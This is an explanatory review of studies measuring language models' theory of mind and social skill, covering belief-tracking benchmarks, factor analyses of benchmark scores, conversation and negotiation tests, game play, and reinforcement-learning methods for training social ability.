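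In a larger study, *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026) gave the same 192 passages to 41 models from five families. Only 14 of the models reliably changed their answers according to what the character had seen. Accuracy across all the passages rose by about 8 percentage points with each tenfold increase in parameters. The OLMo 2 figures above work out at about 14 points, so the rate depends heavily on which models are compared.

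The best models in this study had 13 billion parameters and scored 74.5%, compared with 82.7% for people. Size clearly isn't the only factor, because none of the models of around 70 billion parameters that Trott and colleagues tested separately scored above 73.4%. At 8 points per tenfold increase in size, a model ten times larger than the best ones should roughly match people.

People showed the bias toward error too. Like the models, they were more likely to name the original location after "thinks", and the size of this effect in people fell almost exactly in the middle of the range for models. But people responded much more strongly than the models to what the character had seen. Trott and colleagues ran no non-social control, so the 8 points could come entirely from better reading.

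### How the skill develops during training

Rivière, Jones and Trott (2026) included a non-social control in *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models*. They tested saved copies of models from many points in training, comparing OLMo 2 with Pythia, an older family trained on about a tenth as much text. Pythia models of every size stayed at chance on belief reasoning. The smallest OLMo 2 model also improved little, despite its additional training text. Only the OLMo 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters rose above chance, and only late in training. Belief reasoning therefore needed both a large enough model and enough text, which may be why size alone predicts it so poorly.

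As a control, the researchers asked where the object was at the start and end of the same stories, and who had put it in each place. The 13-billion-parameter model generally improved earlier on these questions than on the belief questions, and reached higher scores. This is some of the most direct evidence on the order in which models learn to track events and beliefs, and it goes against the idea that social skill comes first.

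The model tracked events unevenly, though. It could usually say who had moved the object to its final place, but not who had put it in its first place. The person who moved the object always knows where it is, yet when the question asked where that person "thinks" it is, the model tended to name the old location. It made this mistake more often when the other character had a false belief, as if it had confused the two. A model that worked out beliefs from events should not be able to track one character's beliefs while losing track of who did what. Its successes on false-belief stories may therefore rest partly on separate habits that happen to give the right answer.

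### Conversations with missing listeners

FANToM, a benchmark from 2023, tests beliefs about information instead of beliefs about where an object has moved. Several people chat, one of them leaves, and the others go on talking. The model must then work out who knows what. The benchmark's strictest score gives credit for a piece of information only if the model answers every belief question about it correctly. People scored 87.5%, while the best model at the time, GPT-4, scored 12.3%.

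Models have since closed most of that gap. In a 2026 rerun on 174 of the benchmark's 870 sets of questions, GPT-5.5 scored 67.4%, and Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro all scored above 60%. De Haan and colleagues collected results for some of the models in between. GPT-4o, which doesn't reason before answering, scored 11.1%, about the same as GPT-4. An early version of o1 scored 44.4% and the reasoning model DeepSeek R1 scored 37.9%, but o3-mini never scored above 2%. Much of the early gain therefore came with reasoning models, though not with the small ones. This fits the view that practice at mathematics and code can improve social scores.

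The FANToM scores also allow a rough comparison with general competence. They rose from 12.3% to 67.4% in about two and a half years, a gain of 2.7 in log-odds, or 1.1 a year. Chen and colleagues' benchmark figures imply yearly log-odds gains of 0.9 for software repair, 1.6 for graduate-level science and 2.8 for advanced mathematics. On this measure, keeping track of who knows what improved about as fast as software repair and more slowly than science or mathematics.

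The strict scoring probably exaggerates the gain. Suppose each set had five questions and a model's errors were independent. A score of 12.3% would then mean the model answered about 66% of individual questions correctly, and 67.4% would mean about 92%. That is a gain of 1.8 in log-odds, or 0.7 a year. The periods also differ, and the rerun used a language model to grade answers, while the original used simpler automatic methods. The comparison is too rough to rank belief tracking against software repair, but it gives no sign that belief tracking is improving faster than technical skill.

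The remaining errors are often basic. In one conversation, Josue describes how volunteering in Ecuador changed his priorities, and Nathaniel joins only afterwards. Claude Opus 4.8 answered as though Nathaniel had heard the story. Models also did much better at choosing between two descriptions of what a person believes than at listing everyone who knew a fact. People did about equally well on both, presumably because they use the same understanding of the conversation to answer every question.

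Some of the benchmark's answers are doubtful. In one conversation, a man greets a woman called Nina as "Elena", the name of a woman who had been there earlier. According to the official answer, he believes Nina hasn't heard about his family's New Year's Eve tradition. The model answered that he believes she has, which makes sense if he has mistaken her for Elena. Because of errors like this, even a perfect model might not score 100%.

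FANToM includes factual questions about the same conversations, and these questions could serve as a non-social control. But the rerun compared models only on the belief questions, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from better reading of long conversations.

### A wider range of social tests

False beliefs are only one part of theory of mind. *CogToM* (Tong, Yue and colleagues, 2026) adapts 46 kinds of task, mostly from psychology, into 8,513 multiple-choice questions that cover emotions, desires, intentions, knowledge, perception and indirect language as well as beliefs. Guessing would give a score of 25%. Among the 22 models tested, the Llama 2 models of 2023 scored 45% to 55%, while the best models of late 2025 scored above 80%.

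Larger models usually beat smaller ones from the same family and period. But Qwen2.5, with 7 billion parameters, beat the older Llama 2, with 13 billion, so part of the rise in social skill over time came from better data and training, as it did in other fields.

The rise was uneven. Most models scored between 80% and 95% on emotions, desires and indirect language. On perception, which includes working out what a scene looks like from someone else's position, the median was about 20%. That is worse than guessing, so models must have systematically favored wrong options. Human experts agreed on every answer in some of these tasks. GPT-5.1 scored 96% on questions about hidden emotions, which children master late, but 62% on judging whether someone who has seen something knows about it, which children master early.

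Tong and colleagues take this as a sign that models imitate theory of mind by matching patterns in language, without the grounding in perception that children have. A simpler possible explanation for failures on some of the perception tasks is that models are bad at spatial reasoning, such as imagining a room from the other side, whether or not another person is involved. CogToM's main results include no non-social control that could distinguish these explanations. Without such a control, successes on CogToM are also hard to interpret, since better reading comprehension could raise scores on all 46 tasks.

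The benchmark may also favor some models over others. The researchers used GPT-5.1 to write most of the questions, and revised or discarded any that it answered differently from human annotators. This could have removed some of the questions that GPT-5.1 finds hardest. They also asked every model to reply with just a letter, so models that don't reason by default couldn't work through the problem before answering.

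### Do the tests measure theory of mind?

Like the chess program Maia, a language model might predict people well without reasoning about their minds. Muchovej, Royka and colleagues (2026) argue in *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind* that a theory of mind has to be a single set of principles about how beliefs and desires cause actions. These principles should apply in any setting and allow a model both to predict actions from mental states and to infer mental states from actions. They needn't be the same principles that people use.

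They tested GPT-4o in November 2024 with two small worlds. In the first, Jason stands next to a closed box, and a covered basket is about 50 steps away. Each contains apples, oranges or both, and Jason has beliefs about what is in them. He may like both fruits or only one. He should open the nearby box unless he thinks it holds only fruit he dislikes. The second world has the same logic, but the box and basket become two films, one starting in 5 minutes and the other in 90, the fruits become action and romance, and the walk becomes a wait. The researchers gave the model all 243 combinations of beliefs, desires and facts in each world.

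In the first world, GPT-4o's predictions matched those of a simple model of human reasoning better than they matched versions that ignored beliefs, desires or costs. On a standard benchmark, this would have counted as success. But if GPT-4o had been applying one set of principles, its predictions in the two worlds should have matched almost perfectly, and their correlation was only 0.48. When the researchers gave it Jason's action and asked about his mind instead, its answers about beliefs correlated fairly well across the two worlds (0.78), but its answers about desires hardly did (0.18). When the researchers fed the beliefs and desires that GPT-4o had inferred from an action back in, it often failed to predict that action.

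This is good evidence that GPT-4o's social answers did not come from one consistent theory. Muchovej and colleagues expect other models to do similarly badly, but they tested only this one, which is now old, so their study can't show whether larger models or reasoning models are more consistent. It also lacks a non-social control. GPT-4o might be just as inconsistent about two versions of a puzzle with no people in it, which would suggest a problem with its reasoning in general.

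Matthew Riemer and colleagues raise a different objection in their position paper, *Theory of Mind Benchmarks are Broken for Large Language Models*. They distinguish "literal" theory of mind, the ability to predict what someone will do, from "functional" theory of mind, the ability to act well on that prediction. Most written tests measure only literal theory of mind. A model could correctly predict where Ed will look for his keys and still fail to tell him that Seana has moved them.

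*Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (Sohail, Zhong and colleagues, August 2026) tests action as well as prediction. Models and people played two games against computer opponents. In the first, an employee chooses whether to work or shirk, and an employer chooses whether to inspect. The program playing the employer adapts to the employee's choices, so an employee who always does the same thing does badly. Over 150 rounds, GPT-5 did about as well as people, while GPT-4.1, DeepSeek and Gemini 2.0 Flash did much worse.

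Those three improved a great deal when the researchers asked them to predict the employer's move first, and then used the prediction to pick the best reply. GPT-4.1 rose from 18.5 points a round to 27.8, level with people. Only GPT-4.1 predicted the employer better than chance, so its gain is the only one that could support Riemer's distinction between predicting and acting. DeepSeek's predictions were no better than chance and Gemini's were worse, yet both earned more points, so a model can do better in a social game without reading its opponent. Without the extra step, DeepSeek had chosen to work in only 1% of rounds, so it may have gained simply by becoming less predictable.

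The second game was rock-paper-scissors, with neutral letters in place of the usual names. The opponents reasoned at three different depths, and the deepest considered what the player expected it to do. GPT-5 beat the human average against all three. People did slightly worse against more sophisticated opponents, while GPT-5 did better as the opponents' sophistication increased. A statistical model of its choices suggested that it had adjusted its depth of reasoning to match each opponent. This is a stronger result than success on a familiar story because GPT-5 had to work out each opponent's strategy as it played.

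But those opponents were computer programs that followed fixed rules, so a player good at spotting patterns in sequences could beat them without thinking about minds. Sohail and colleagues report no non-social version of either game. Researchers could easily make one by giving models the same sequences and payoffs but describing them as a machine's output. If GPT-5 did just as well on that version, its advantage over people would reflect the same kind of skill it shows in mathematics and puzzles.

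## Whether social scores follow general ability across models

Belief tests examine one skill at a time and usually lack a non-social control. Researchers can also give many models many tests and check whether the models that lead on technical tests also lead on social ones. If they do, testers can largely predict a model's social scores from its general scores.

### How factor analysis works

The analysis starts from a table with a row for each model and a column for each test. Researchers use it to calculate the correlation between every pair of tests. A correlation of 1 means that models' scores on the two tests rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means that they are unrelated. An invented correlation table for four tests might look like this:

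| | Mathematics | Coding | False beliefs | Emotions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 1 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Coding | 0.8 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| False beliefs | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Emotions | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 1 |

In this example, a model's mathematics score predicts its coding score well but its social scores poorly. Factor analysis reduces such a table to a few underlying dimensions, or factors. In the simplest version, principal component analysis, the leading factor is the weighted combination of tests that captures the most variation between models. Here it is a plain average of all four tests, and it captures (1 + 0.8 + 0.3 + 0.3) / 4 = 60% of the variation. The next factor, which is what a separate social factor would look like, is the difference between a model's social and technical scores, and it captures (1 + 0.8 − 0.3 − 0.3) / 4 = 30%.

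If every correlation were 0.8 instead, the average would capture 85% of the variation. The remaining 15% would be split evenly among three minor factors, with no sign of a social factor.

A factor can only appear if the tests cover it. Removing the two social tests from the table above leaves a single factor that explains 90% of the variation. The social factor disappears even though the models are the same.

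### Standard tests share one factor but are hardly social

*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) analyzed the scores of 156 models on ten well-known benchmarks, using data from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. One factor explained 75% of the variation in scores. Each benchmark's correlation with that factor, called its loading, ranged from 0.77 for Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, to 0.94 for GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level science test. The square of a loading is the share of that benchmark's variation that the factor explains, and the 75% is the average of these shares across the ten benchmarks.

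None of the ten tests is dedicated to social skill. They cover mathematics, science, coding, long documents and following instructions. The closest is τ-Bench, which tests agents that must talk with a user while carrying out a task. Its loading is 0.82, so the general factor explains 67% of its variation, compared with 59% for Humanity's Last Exam. Skill at dealing with a user therefore doesn't seem unusually independent of general ability, though an agent could probably do well on τ-Bench without being very perceptive.

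A new test can still be unrelated to the standard ones. Haznitrama and colleagues adapted three psychological tests for language models and gave them to ten models. The models' average scores on the new tests correlated strongly with their average on standard benchmarks (0.86), but their scores on one set of visual puzzles barely correlated with it (0.09). With only ten models, the true correlation for the puzzles could be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.7. Researchers could check a social test the same way, preferably with many more models.

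In 2023, Ryan Burnell and colleagues analyzed 29 models and found three factors, which they named reasoning, comprehension and core language modeling. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, suspected that their comprehension factor mostly reflected model size. To test this, Kearns analyzed the scores of 4,395 open models on 19 tasks from the BIG-Bench Hard benchmark. An ordinary factor analysis gave one dominant factor, which accounted for 72% of the variation that the tasks shared and rose with the number of parameters. Kearns then added model size to the analysis and allowed for the S-shaped curve that test scores tend to follow as models grow. No single factor dominated after these changes, and the three largest accounted for 41%, 36% and 14%.

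Kearns concludes that the dominant factor was largely a proxy for model size. But an analysis that allowed for the curve and left out size gave almost the same three shares (41%, 37% and 14%), so the factor seems to have broken up because of the change of scale rather than the information about size. The same problem arises when comparing gains in percentages and in log-odds. All three factors also rise with size, so they are still related.

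A few of the 19 tasks are loosely social, such as detecting sarcasm and picking which small change to a name is funny. These tasks shared a factor with tasks on cause and effect, logical deduction and formal fallacies. If models had a separate social skill, the social tasks might have formed their own group. The shared factor starts to rise at larger model sizes than the one for simple counting and reading tables, but at smaller sizes than the one for keeping track of many steps. Model size predicted scores on the humor task better than on any other, explaining 52% of the differences between models. These results are evidence that some social skills grow with general ability, but detecting a sarcastic sentence is much simpler than handling a conversation.

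### Whether the general factor is weakening

A general factor can look stronger than it is when the models span a wide range of ability. Among children aged 4 to 12, shoe size correlates with vocabulary because older children have bigger feet and know more words. Similarly, newer models beat older ones at nearly everything, so nearly any two tests will correlate across several years of releases.

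Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, estimated how much release date contributes to the correlation between test scores, using 19 models and five tests of knowledge, science, mathematics and code. One factor explained 90% of the variation in scores. After Krakauer subtracted each test's linear trend by release date, one factor still explained 77%. Models that score above the trend for their release date on one test therefore tend to do so on the others. In people, a general factor typically explains 40% to 60% of the variation in scores on mental tests.

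The factor may also have weakened. It explained 92% of the variation among seven models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but 77% among seven released in the following six months. Krakauer attributes the fall to developers specializing in areas such as code or long chains of reasoning. Among models released after that, it explained 64% of the variation on a slightly different set of tests, but this figure comes from only four models. No second factor was statistically significant in any group large enough to test.

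Krakauer also looks for specialization in the correlations between tests that remain after removing the general factor. These average −0.24, close to what we would expect if no model specialized. A model that is above its own general level on one test must be below it on others, so for five equally related tests the average would be −1 / (5 − 1) = −0.25. The negative average is therefore not evidence that progress in one skill causes losses in another. The correlations for individual pairs of tests are more informative. They remained positive for competition mathematics and graduate-level science (0.59) and for school arithmetic and coding (0.53).

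If the general factor is weakening, general scores are becoming worse at predicting any particular skill, including social skill. But two groups of seven models are weak evidence for a trend, and none of the five tests measures social skill.

### What SocialArena measures

SocialArena tests social skill directly. In *Social Arena*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had 15 models play characters in 5,702 scenarios. In one, two former colleagues meet at a café. Alex left to start a company, which has just raised money. Jamie stayed, and has worked three weekends in a row because people who left the department weren't replaced. The model plays Alex, first writing Alex's private thoughts about what each of them feels, wants or believes, and then replying in one to three sentences.

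Two models answer each scenario, and at least three trained annotators compare the answers without knowing which models wrote them. Each annotator picks the better answer or calls both good or both poor, and explains why. The majority vote decides the result. The Elo system from chess converts the 17,676 votes into a rating for each model. A win against a strong opponent raises a model's rating more than a win against a weak one.

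The annotators agreed far more often than chance. All three gave the same verdict 39% of the time, compared with 6% for random guessing, and they gave three different verdicts 8% of the time, compared with 38% for random guessing. But in most cases at least one annotator disagreed with the others, so the ratings partly reflect taste.

OpenAI's GPT-5.1, Alibaba's Qwen3-Max and ByteDance's Doubao-Seed-1.8 took the top three places with similar ratings. Small models such as Qwen3-32B and gpt-oss-20b came last.

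Wang and colleagues report that models are much weaker at choosing what to do than at understanding people. A model might notice that Jamie feels left behind and still reply in a way that makes Jamie feel worse. This would fit Riemer's distinction between predicting and acting. The evidence comes from the annotators' written comments, which the researchers sorted into 100 topics. Six of the ten most common topics concerned behavior. But so did 60 of all 100 topics, so we would expect about six in the top ten even if behavior topics were no more common than the others. Comments on models' understanding of people were also overwhelmingly negative. Models may well act worse than they understand, but these comment counts are weak evidence for it.

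### Is social skill "largely orthogonal" to problem-solving?

Wang and colleagues also conclude that social intelligence is "largely orthogonal to problem-solving abilities". That would imply a correlation close to zero between SocialArena ratings and general benchmark scores, but they don't report the correlation. Instead they cite models that match others on science, coding and agentic benchmarks but rank well below them on SocialArena. Their two examples are Alibaba's Qwen3.5, which trails the company's Qwen3-Max, and Z.ai's GLM-5, which trails Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

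Fifteen models make 105 pairs, and some pairs would have similar general ability but different social scores even if the two were closely related. If the correlation were 0.8, general ability would explain 0.8² = 64% of the variation in social scores. The remaining 36% corresponds to a standard deviation of √0.36 = 0.6, so the gap in social scores between two models with the same general ability would have a standard deviation of 0.6 × √2 ≈ 0.85. About 24% of such pairs would differ in social skill by at least one standard deviation, compared with 48% if the correlation were zero. Two selected pairs are therefore not enough to establish whether the correlation is high or zero.

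The number of comparisons is a smaller problem. Each pair of models was compared only 50 to 80 times, and with about 56 comparisons the margin of error on a win rate is plus or minus 13 percentage points. But a model's rating draws on nearly 800 comparisons across all 14 opponents, which cuts the margin to about 3.5 points. A large gap in the ratings is therefore probably real, but we don't know how typical the two pairs are.

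The SocialArena leaderboard also counts against the claim. Small models came last, and they are usually weaker at mathematics and code too, which would be an odd coincidence if the skills were unrelated. Scores on SimBench, which tests how well models predict people's answers to surveys and experiments, also correlate strongly with general benchmarks. More plausibly, general ability largely determines how well a model does socially, and training choices raise or lower its performance somewhat. The two Qwen models are consistent with this, since they differ even though the same company made both.

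The results don't point to a single social skill either. Separate rankings of the models for different kinds of scenario, such as conflict, friendship, family and romance, often had little in common, even though each ranking was fairly stable when its data was split in half. In a factor analysis, social tests that correlate weakly with one another would not form one strong social factor.

### Testing whether social skill is pulling ahead

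Even a high correlation between social and general scores wouldn't show whether social skill outpaces general competence, because two skills can rise together while one rises faster than expected from the other. Researchers could predict each model's social score from its general score and check whether the actual score minus the predicted score grows over time. The general score has to exclude the social test, or the test would help predict itself.

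Suppose two models came out in each of three years, with the invented scores below. Among the 2024 models, 10 extra points of general score go with 5 extra points of social score, so the prediction is:

predicted social score = 20 + 0.5 × general score

| Year | General score | Social score | Predicted social score | Leftover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 0 |
| 2024 | 50 | 45 | 45 | 0 |
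| 2025 | 50 | 48 | 45 | 3 |
| 2025 | 60 | 53 | 50 | 3 |
| 2026 | 60 | 56 | 50 | 6 |
| 2026 | 70 | 61 | 55 | 6 |

The leftover grows by 3 points a year, so social skill is rising faster than general ability predicts. It still gains fewer points a year than general ability (8 against 10), so whether it "outpaces" general ability depends on whether we compare its gain with the predicted gain or with the gain in general ability.

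If researchers fitted one line to all six models at once, the leftovers would grow by only 0.8 points a year. Newer models have higher general scores, so researchers would mistake most of the change over time for an effect of general ability. In this example, release date explains 73% of the variation in general scores, and the method recovers only the other 27% of the true trend. The same problem occurs in real data, where Krakauer found that release date explained between 47% and 72% of the variation in scores on individual benchmarks. Researchers can avoid the error by fitting the line to models of similar age, as in the table, or by estimating the effects of general score and date together.

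Other errors can create a trend where there is none. If the general score is noisy, the fitted line will be too flat, and newer models will seem to do better on social tests than their general scores predict. The same happens if the best models are close to the maximum on the general tests, because their general scores stop rising while their social scores keep rising. Averaging many general tests that are still hard would reduce both problems.

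To measure the effect of scale, researchers would replace the release date with the logarithm of the computation used in training. This is easiest with open models, because developers often don't disclose how much computation they used to train commercial ones.

The test also needs many models. Suppose models with the same general score and release date differ by about 5 points on the social test, release dates have a standard deviation of 0.8 years, and date explains 72% of the variation in general scores. With 15 models, the margin of error on the yearly trend would be about 6 points, twice the trend in the table. Detecting that trend with 80% probability would take about 120 models.

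SocialArena's annotation cost $132,400, or about $7.50 a vote. At that price, rating 120 models with the same precision would cost about $1 million. AI judges would be cheaper, but the four that Wang and colleagues tried matched the experts' verdicts only 43% to 45% of the time, compared with 84% for a human annotator. Tests with an answer key don't need judges. Kearns's data include sarcasm scores and parameter counts for 4,395 models, so researchers could now run a version of the test on that narrow skill, using model size instead of release date.

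## Conversations, games and simulated social tasks

In SocialArena, models write a single reply to a character and get no response. In a real conversation, the other person reacts and the speaker has to adjust. Interactive tests include this back-and-forth, which makes them more realistic but harder to score.

### Scoring an action instead of an answer

A written test that asks where Ed thinks his keys are has one right answer. A household robot that saw Seana move the keys might reasonably tell Ed right away, wait until he looks for them, or fetch them. If it does nothing useful, it may have misjudged what Ed knows, understood but not thought to tell him, or tried to fetch the keys and failed to pick them up. The result also depends on Ed, since a model may do well with an easygoing partner and badly with a stubborn one.

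SOTOPIA (Zhou and colleagues, 2024) was an early template for such tests. Two models play characters with private goals. In one scene, Mia wants to finish a level of her video game and Benjamin wants help with a speech. According to *SAVOIR* (Feng, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), the main score is how far a character achieves its goal, from 0 to 10. Six other scores cover things like staying in character, keeping secrets and preserving the relationship. A language model gives all the scores, so a character may earn points for sounding skillful to it.

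Some tests rely on facts, such as who won a game or where an object ended up, instead of a judge's opinion. But an agent can play badly and still get a good result. A buyer may get a low price only because the seller gave in too easily. *TERMS-Bench* (2026), a test of price negotiation, therefore uses the simulated environment to check an agent's conduct as well as the final deal.

### Simulated households

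In *LUDIUS*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) put models in charge of a simulated household robot. The model receives the robot's camera view and what residents say, and it issues commands such as speak, search and carry. Of the benchmark's 750 scored episodes, 450 cover 15 social skills in three households. Before each episode, every model receives the same record of the week so far, in which the robot has always behaved correctly.

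Each episode has one appropriate outcome. In one, a small child mistakes a cup of wine for juice and asks for it. The robot passes only if it moves the cup, because refusing would still leave the wine within the child's reach. When success depends on what the robot says, a language model checks the robot's words against a list of criteria. The model's judgments matched the majority of three human annotators about 90% of the time.

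The theory-of-mind episodes require the kind of action that Riemer's "functional" theory of mind describes. In one example, a resident has a rotten apple thrown away while her housemate is out. When the housemate asks the robot to bring the apple, the robot should explain that it is gone. The best models from six developers passed 66.1% of these episodes on average, which placed theory of mind 14th of the 15 skills. They passed 87.4% of episodes on remembering people's preferences and routines, and all six did worse on theory of mind.

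The exact rank means little, because there were only about 30 episodes per skill and the three lowest skills all scored between 63% and 68%. The average also covers a wide range, from 26.7% for the weakest of the six models to 86.7% for the strongest.

Kim and colleagues also scored whether the robot tried to do something appropriate ("reasoning") and how many of its commands worked ("execution"). The table shows their results averaged over all 750 episodes.

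| Model | Success | Reasoning | Execution |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 83.5% | 89.3% | 92.2% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 82.0% | 89.2% | 90.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 75.9% | 85.5% | 94.6% |
| Kimi K3 | 69.3% | 79.3% | 74.0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 60.5% | 68.3% | 83.5% |
| GPT-4o | 24.3% | 53.3% | 48.4% |

Across the 13 models that Kim and colleagues tested before any extra training, success correlated more strongly with reasoning (0.98) than with execution (0.89). Part of the difference may arise because the same judge model that scored reasoning also judged success in some cases.

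The ranking broadly matches general ability. The newest commercial models lead, most open models trail them, and GPT-4o, from 2024, comes last. But GPT-4o's score exaggerates its social weakness, because it often wrote a reply as plain text without using the robot's speech command, so the residents heard nothing. The software around a model also affects its score. With a minimal interface, GPT-5.6 Sol passed 46.2% of the household episodes. Better tools, a searchable memory and clearer instructions raised that to 79.5%, a gain more than four times as large as the gap between the best and worst of the six leading commercial models.

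### Reading a message and answering it

*SI-Bench* (Huang, Zhao and Gao, 2025) separates understanding from action in a different way. It uses 312 real conversations from a Chinese social networking app, each ending with a message that is hard to answer, such as a brush-off or a test of the other person's sincerity. Eight models and one graduate student with a background in psychology each analyzed the final messages and wrote replies. Three annotators gave each analysis and each reply 0, 5 or 10 points.

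The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, beat the student at explaining the sender's motivation (8.0 against 5.7) and emotional attitude (9.1 against 7.0). But the student wrote better replies, scoring 6.4 against Gemini's 5.9, and no other model scored above 5.5. SocialArena reported a similar gap between understanding and behavior.

The models' advantage in understanding may come partly from the scoring. Full marks required deep insight, and the models wrote longer, more detailed analyses than the student, who may have understood just as much but written less. The human baseline was also a single student, and an expert negotiator or therapist might have scored higher on both parts.

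A model's skill at explaining motivation also didn't always match its skill at replying. Doubao-1.5-Pro-Character had by far the lowest score for explaining motivation (2.6, compared with 5.6 for GPT-4o), but its replies scored higher than GPT-4o's (5.0 compared with 4.5). Gemini 2.5 Pro, a leading general model at the time, came first on both, so general ability probably helped, but it doesn't explain the order of the lower-ranked models.

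Writing an analysis first did not reliably improve the models' replies. For all eight models and the student, annotators preferred the reply written without an analysis more often than not. The average scores are less clear, since three of the models scored slightly higher with the analysis. The large gains from reasoning on FANToM's belief questions do not carry over to these replies.

### Negotiation

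If a seller learns that a buyer cares most about a long warranty, the seller can offer one in return for a higher price. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models make such trades. Two copies of Qwen3-235B negotiated ten terms of a car sale, including price, color and delivery date. The researchers gave each side random preferences and told the buyer, the seller, both or neither what the other side cared about. They scored each agent's result from 0, where it would rather walk away, to 1, its ideal deal.

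| Who knew the other side's preferences | Buyer's result | Seller's result | No deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.650 | 0.446 | 13% |
| Buyer only | 0.666 | 0.440 | 12% |
| Seller only | 0.719 | 0.402 | 22% |
| Both | 0.729 | 0.419 | 14% |

Telling the seller what the buyer wanted helped the buyer, whose gain of 0.069 is more than three times its standard error. The seller's loss of 0.044 is less than twice its standard error and could be chance, but a competent bargainer should have gained from the information, and there is no sign that the seller did.

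In their written reasoning, informed agents usually identified the other side's priorities correctly by the middle of the negotiation. Sellers then tended to give buyers what they wanted without asking for anything in return, while buyers held back what they thought sellers wanted. The final price depended much more on the first price mentioned than on how much either side cared about price. Requiring both agents to name a concession and a request before each offer did not make the deals more efficient.

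The study used only Qwen3-235B, with a repeat on DeepSeek-R1, so it can't be used to rank models. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) compares tiers of models in supply-chain bargaining. The more capable models got more value out of their deals, so in this respect negotiation does follow general ability. Overall, the models closed 98.9% of their deals but took about three rounds, while an ideal bargainer would need 1.25. After allowing for the cost of delay, they kept 66% of the available value, compared with 96% for the ideal bargainer.

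Models also tend to concede to people where a person would hold out, and a persistent human can exploit them, according to a review of earlier studies in *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes* (2026). Training models to win human approval could be part of the reason.

### Poker and Werewolf

Games with hidden information reward players who can work out what others know or intend. *Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) had leading models from early 2026 play two such games, poker and Werewolf, as well as chess, where nothing is hidden. In poker, each pair of models played 20,000 hands of two-player Texas Hold'em, in blocks of 100, and saw each other's cards after every hand so they could learn the opponent's habits. They played every deal twice with the seats swapped, which removes much of the luck.

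| Model | Chess rating | Big blinds won per 100 poker hands |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1325 | −15.2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1297 | +5.5 |
| o3 | 1009 | +29.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 933 | +46.6 |
| Grok 4 | 773 | +27.1 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 632 | −19.2 |
| GPT-5 mini | 525 | −94.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 236 | +17.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 189 | +12.8 |

Gemini 3 Pro was the best of the nine models at chess but lost money at poker, while two of the worst chess players made a profit. The rank correlation between the two games is only 0.12, though nine models are too few for a precise estimate. The low correlation doesn't necessarily mean that poker tests a separate social skill. Gemini 3 Pro may have lost because it folded too often, which is poor strategy however well a player understands the opponent. It voluntarily put money into the pot in only 55% of hands, compared with 96% for GPT-5.2, and a player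 who folds that often in a two-player game keeps losing the compulsory bets.

Werewolf is the more social game. Two of the eight players are secretly werewolves, who try to eliminate the others without being exposed. Everyone debates in ordinary language and votes on whom to remove, so players must lie, spot lies and form alliances. Over about 31,500 games, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash ranked highest, as they had in chess. GPT-5 mini, one of the smaller models, came last, as it did in poker. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast did badly as the Seer, a player with secret information who must share it without attracting suspicion.

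The poker rankings are the least like the others, whereas we would expect Werewolf to differ most from chess if social skill were separate from general problem-solving. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues don't compare their rankings with general benchmarks, so chess is the only non-social reference, and it is a narrow one.

Specialized systems reached a high level in these games much earlier. In 2022 Cicero, which combined a language model with a separate system for strategic reasoning, played Diplomacy, a game of negotiation and broken alliances, at a human level. General language models were still poor at mathematics and programming at the time. Developers could therefore build a skilled social player, at least for one game, well before AI models became broadly competent.

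### Training social skill directly

Three recent projects trained language models for social skill using reinforcement learning. They differ mainly in what they reward.

Wu, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Social-R1*, trained on 700 difficult multiple-choice questions about beliefs, desires, emotions and the like. Their reward has this general form:

reward = format × (correct answer + quality of reasoning) × length

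The quality score depends on whether the model reasons in order, from the story's clues to their meaning, then to the characters' goals and finally to an answer, and on whether each step fits the story. Because the length term multiplies everything else, a rambling or repetitive response scores low even if it is right. The training raised Qwen3-4B's average score on eight written tests from 58% to 69% and Qwen3-8B's from 59% to 73%. Rewarding only correct answers gave Qwen3-8B about four fifths of its gain. That fits the expectation that mind-modeling is easier to reward than persuasion.

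The trained 4-billion-parameter model beat the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on seven of the eight tests. When Wu and colleagues prompted Llama to reason step by step, Llama won five of the eight, but the small model still had the higher average. The trained 8-billion-parameter model's average beat DeepSeek-R1's (71%) but not OpenAI o3's (74%).

Feng and colleagues trained on conversations, where the difficulty is deciding which lines deserve credit for the result. They borrowed a solution from game theory, the Shapley value. Suppose a speaker has three lines. The value of any subset of them is the score we would expect if the conversation contained only those lines and then continued, which the researchers estimate by simulating the rest. They add the lines one at a time, in every possible order, and average how much each line adds. In their illustration, the second line adds 1.2 when it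 comes first (two of the six orders), 0.8 after the first line alone, 1.0 after the third line alone, and 0.6 after both others (two orders):

(1.2 + 1.2 + 0.8 + 1.0 + 0.6 + 0.6) / 6 = 0.9

A second model learns to predict these values, and its predictions serve as the reward. The method raised a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's goal score from 5.90 to 7.18 on SOTOPIA's 14 hardest scenarios, with GPT-4o as the partner. GPT-4o scored 6.97 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 6.64.

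But the training used SOTOPIA's own scoring system, so the model may partly have learned what that system rewards. It also did worse against better partners, scoring 6.64 against Claude Sonnet 4.5 and about 18% lower against Gemini 3 Pro. In a small human evaluation, though, five experts rated its replies as more strategic than those from an earlier training method (4.1 against 3.4 out of 5).

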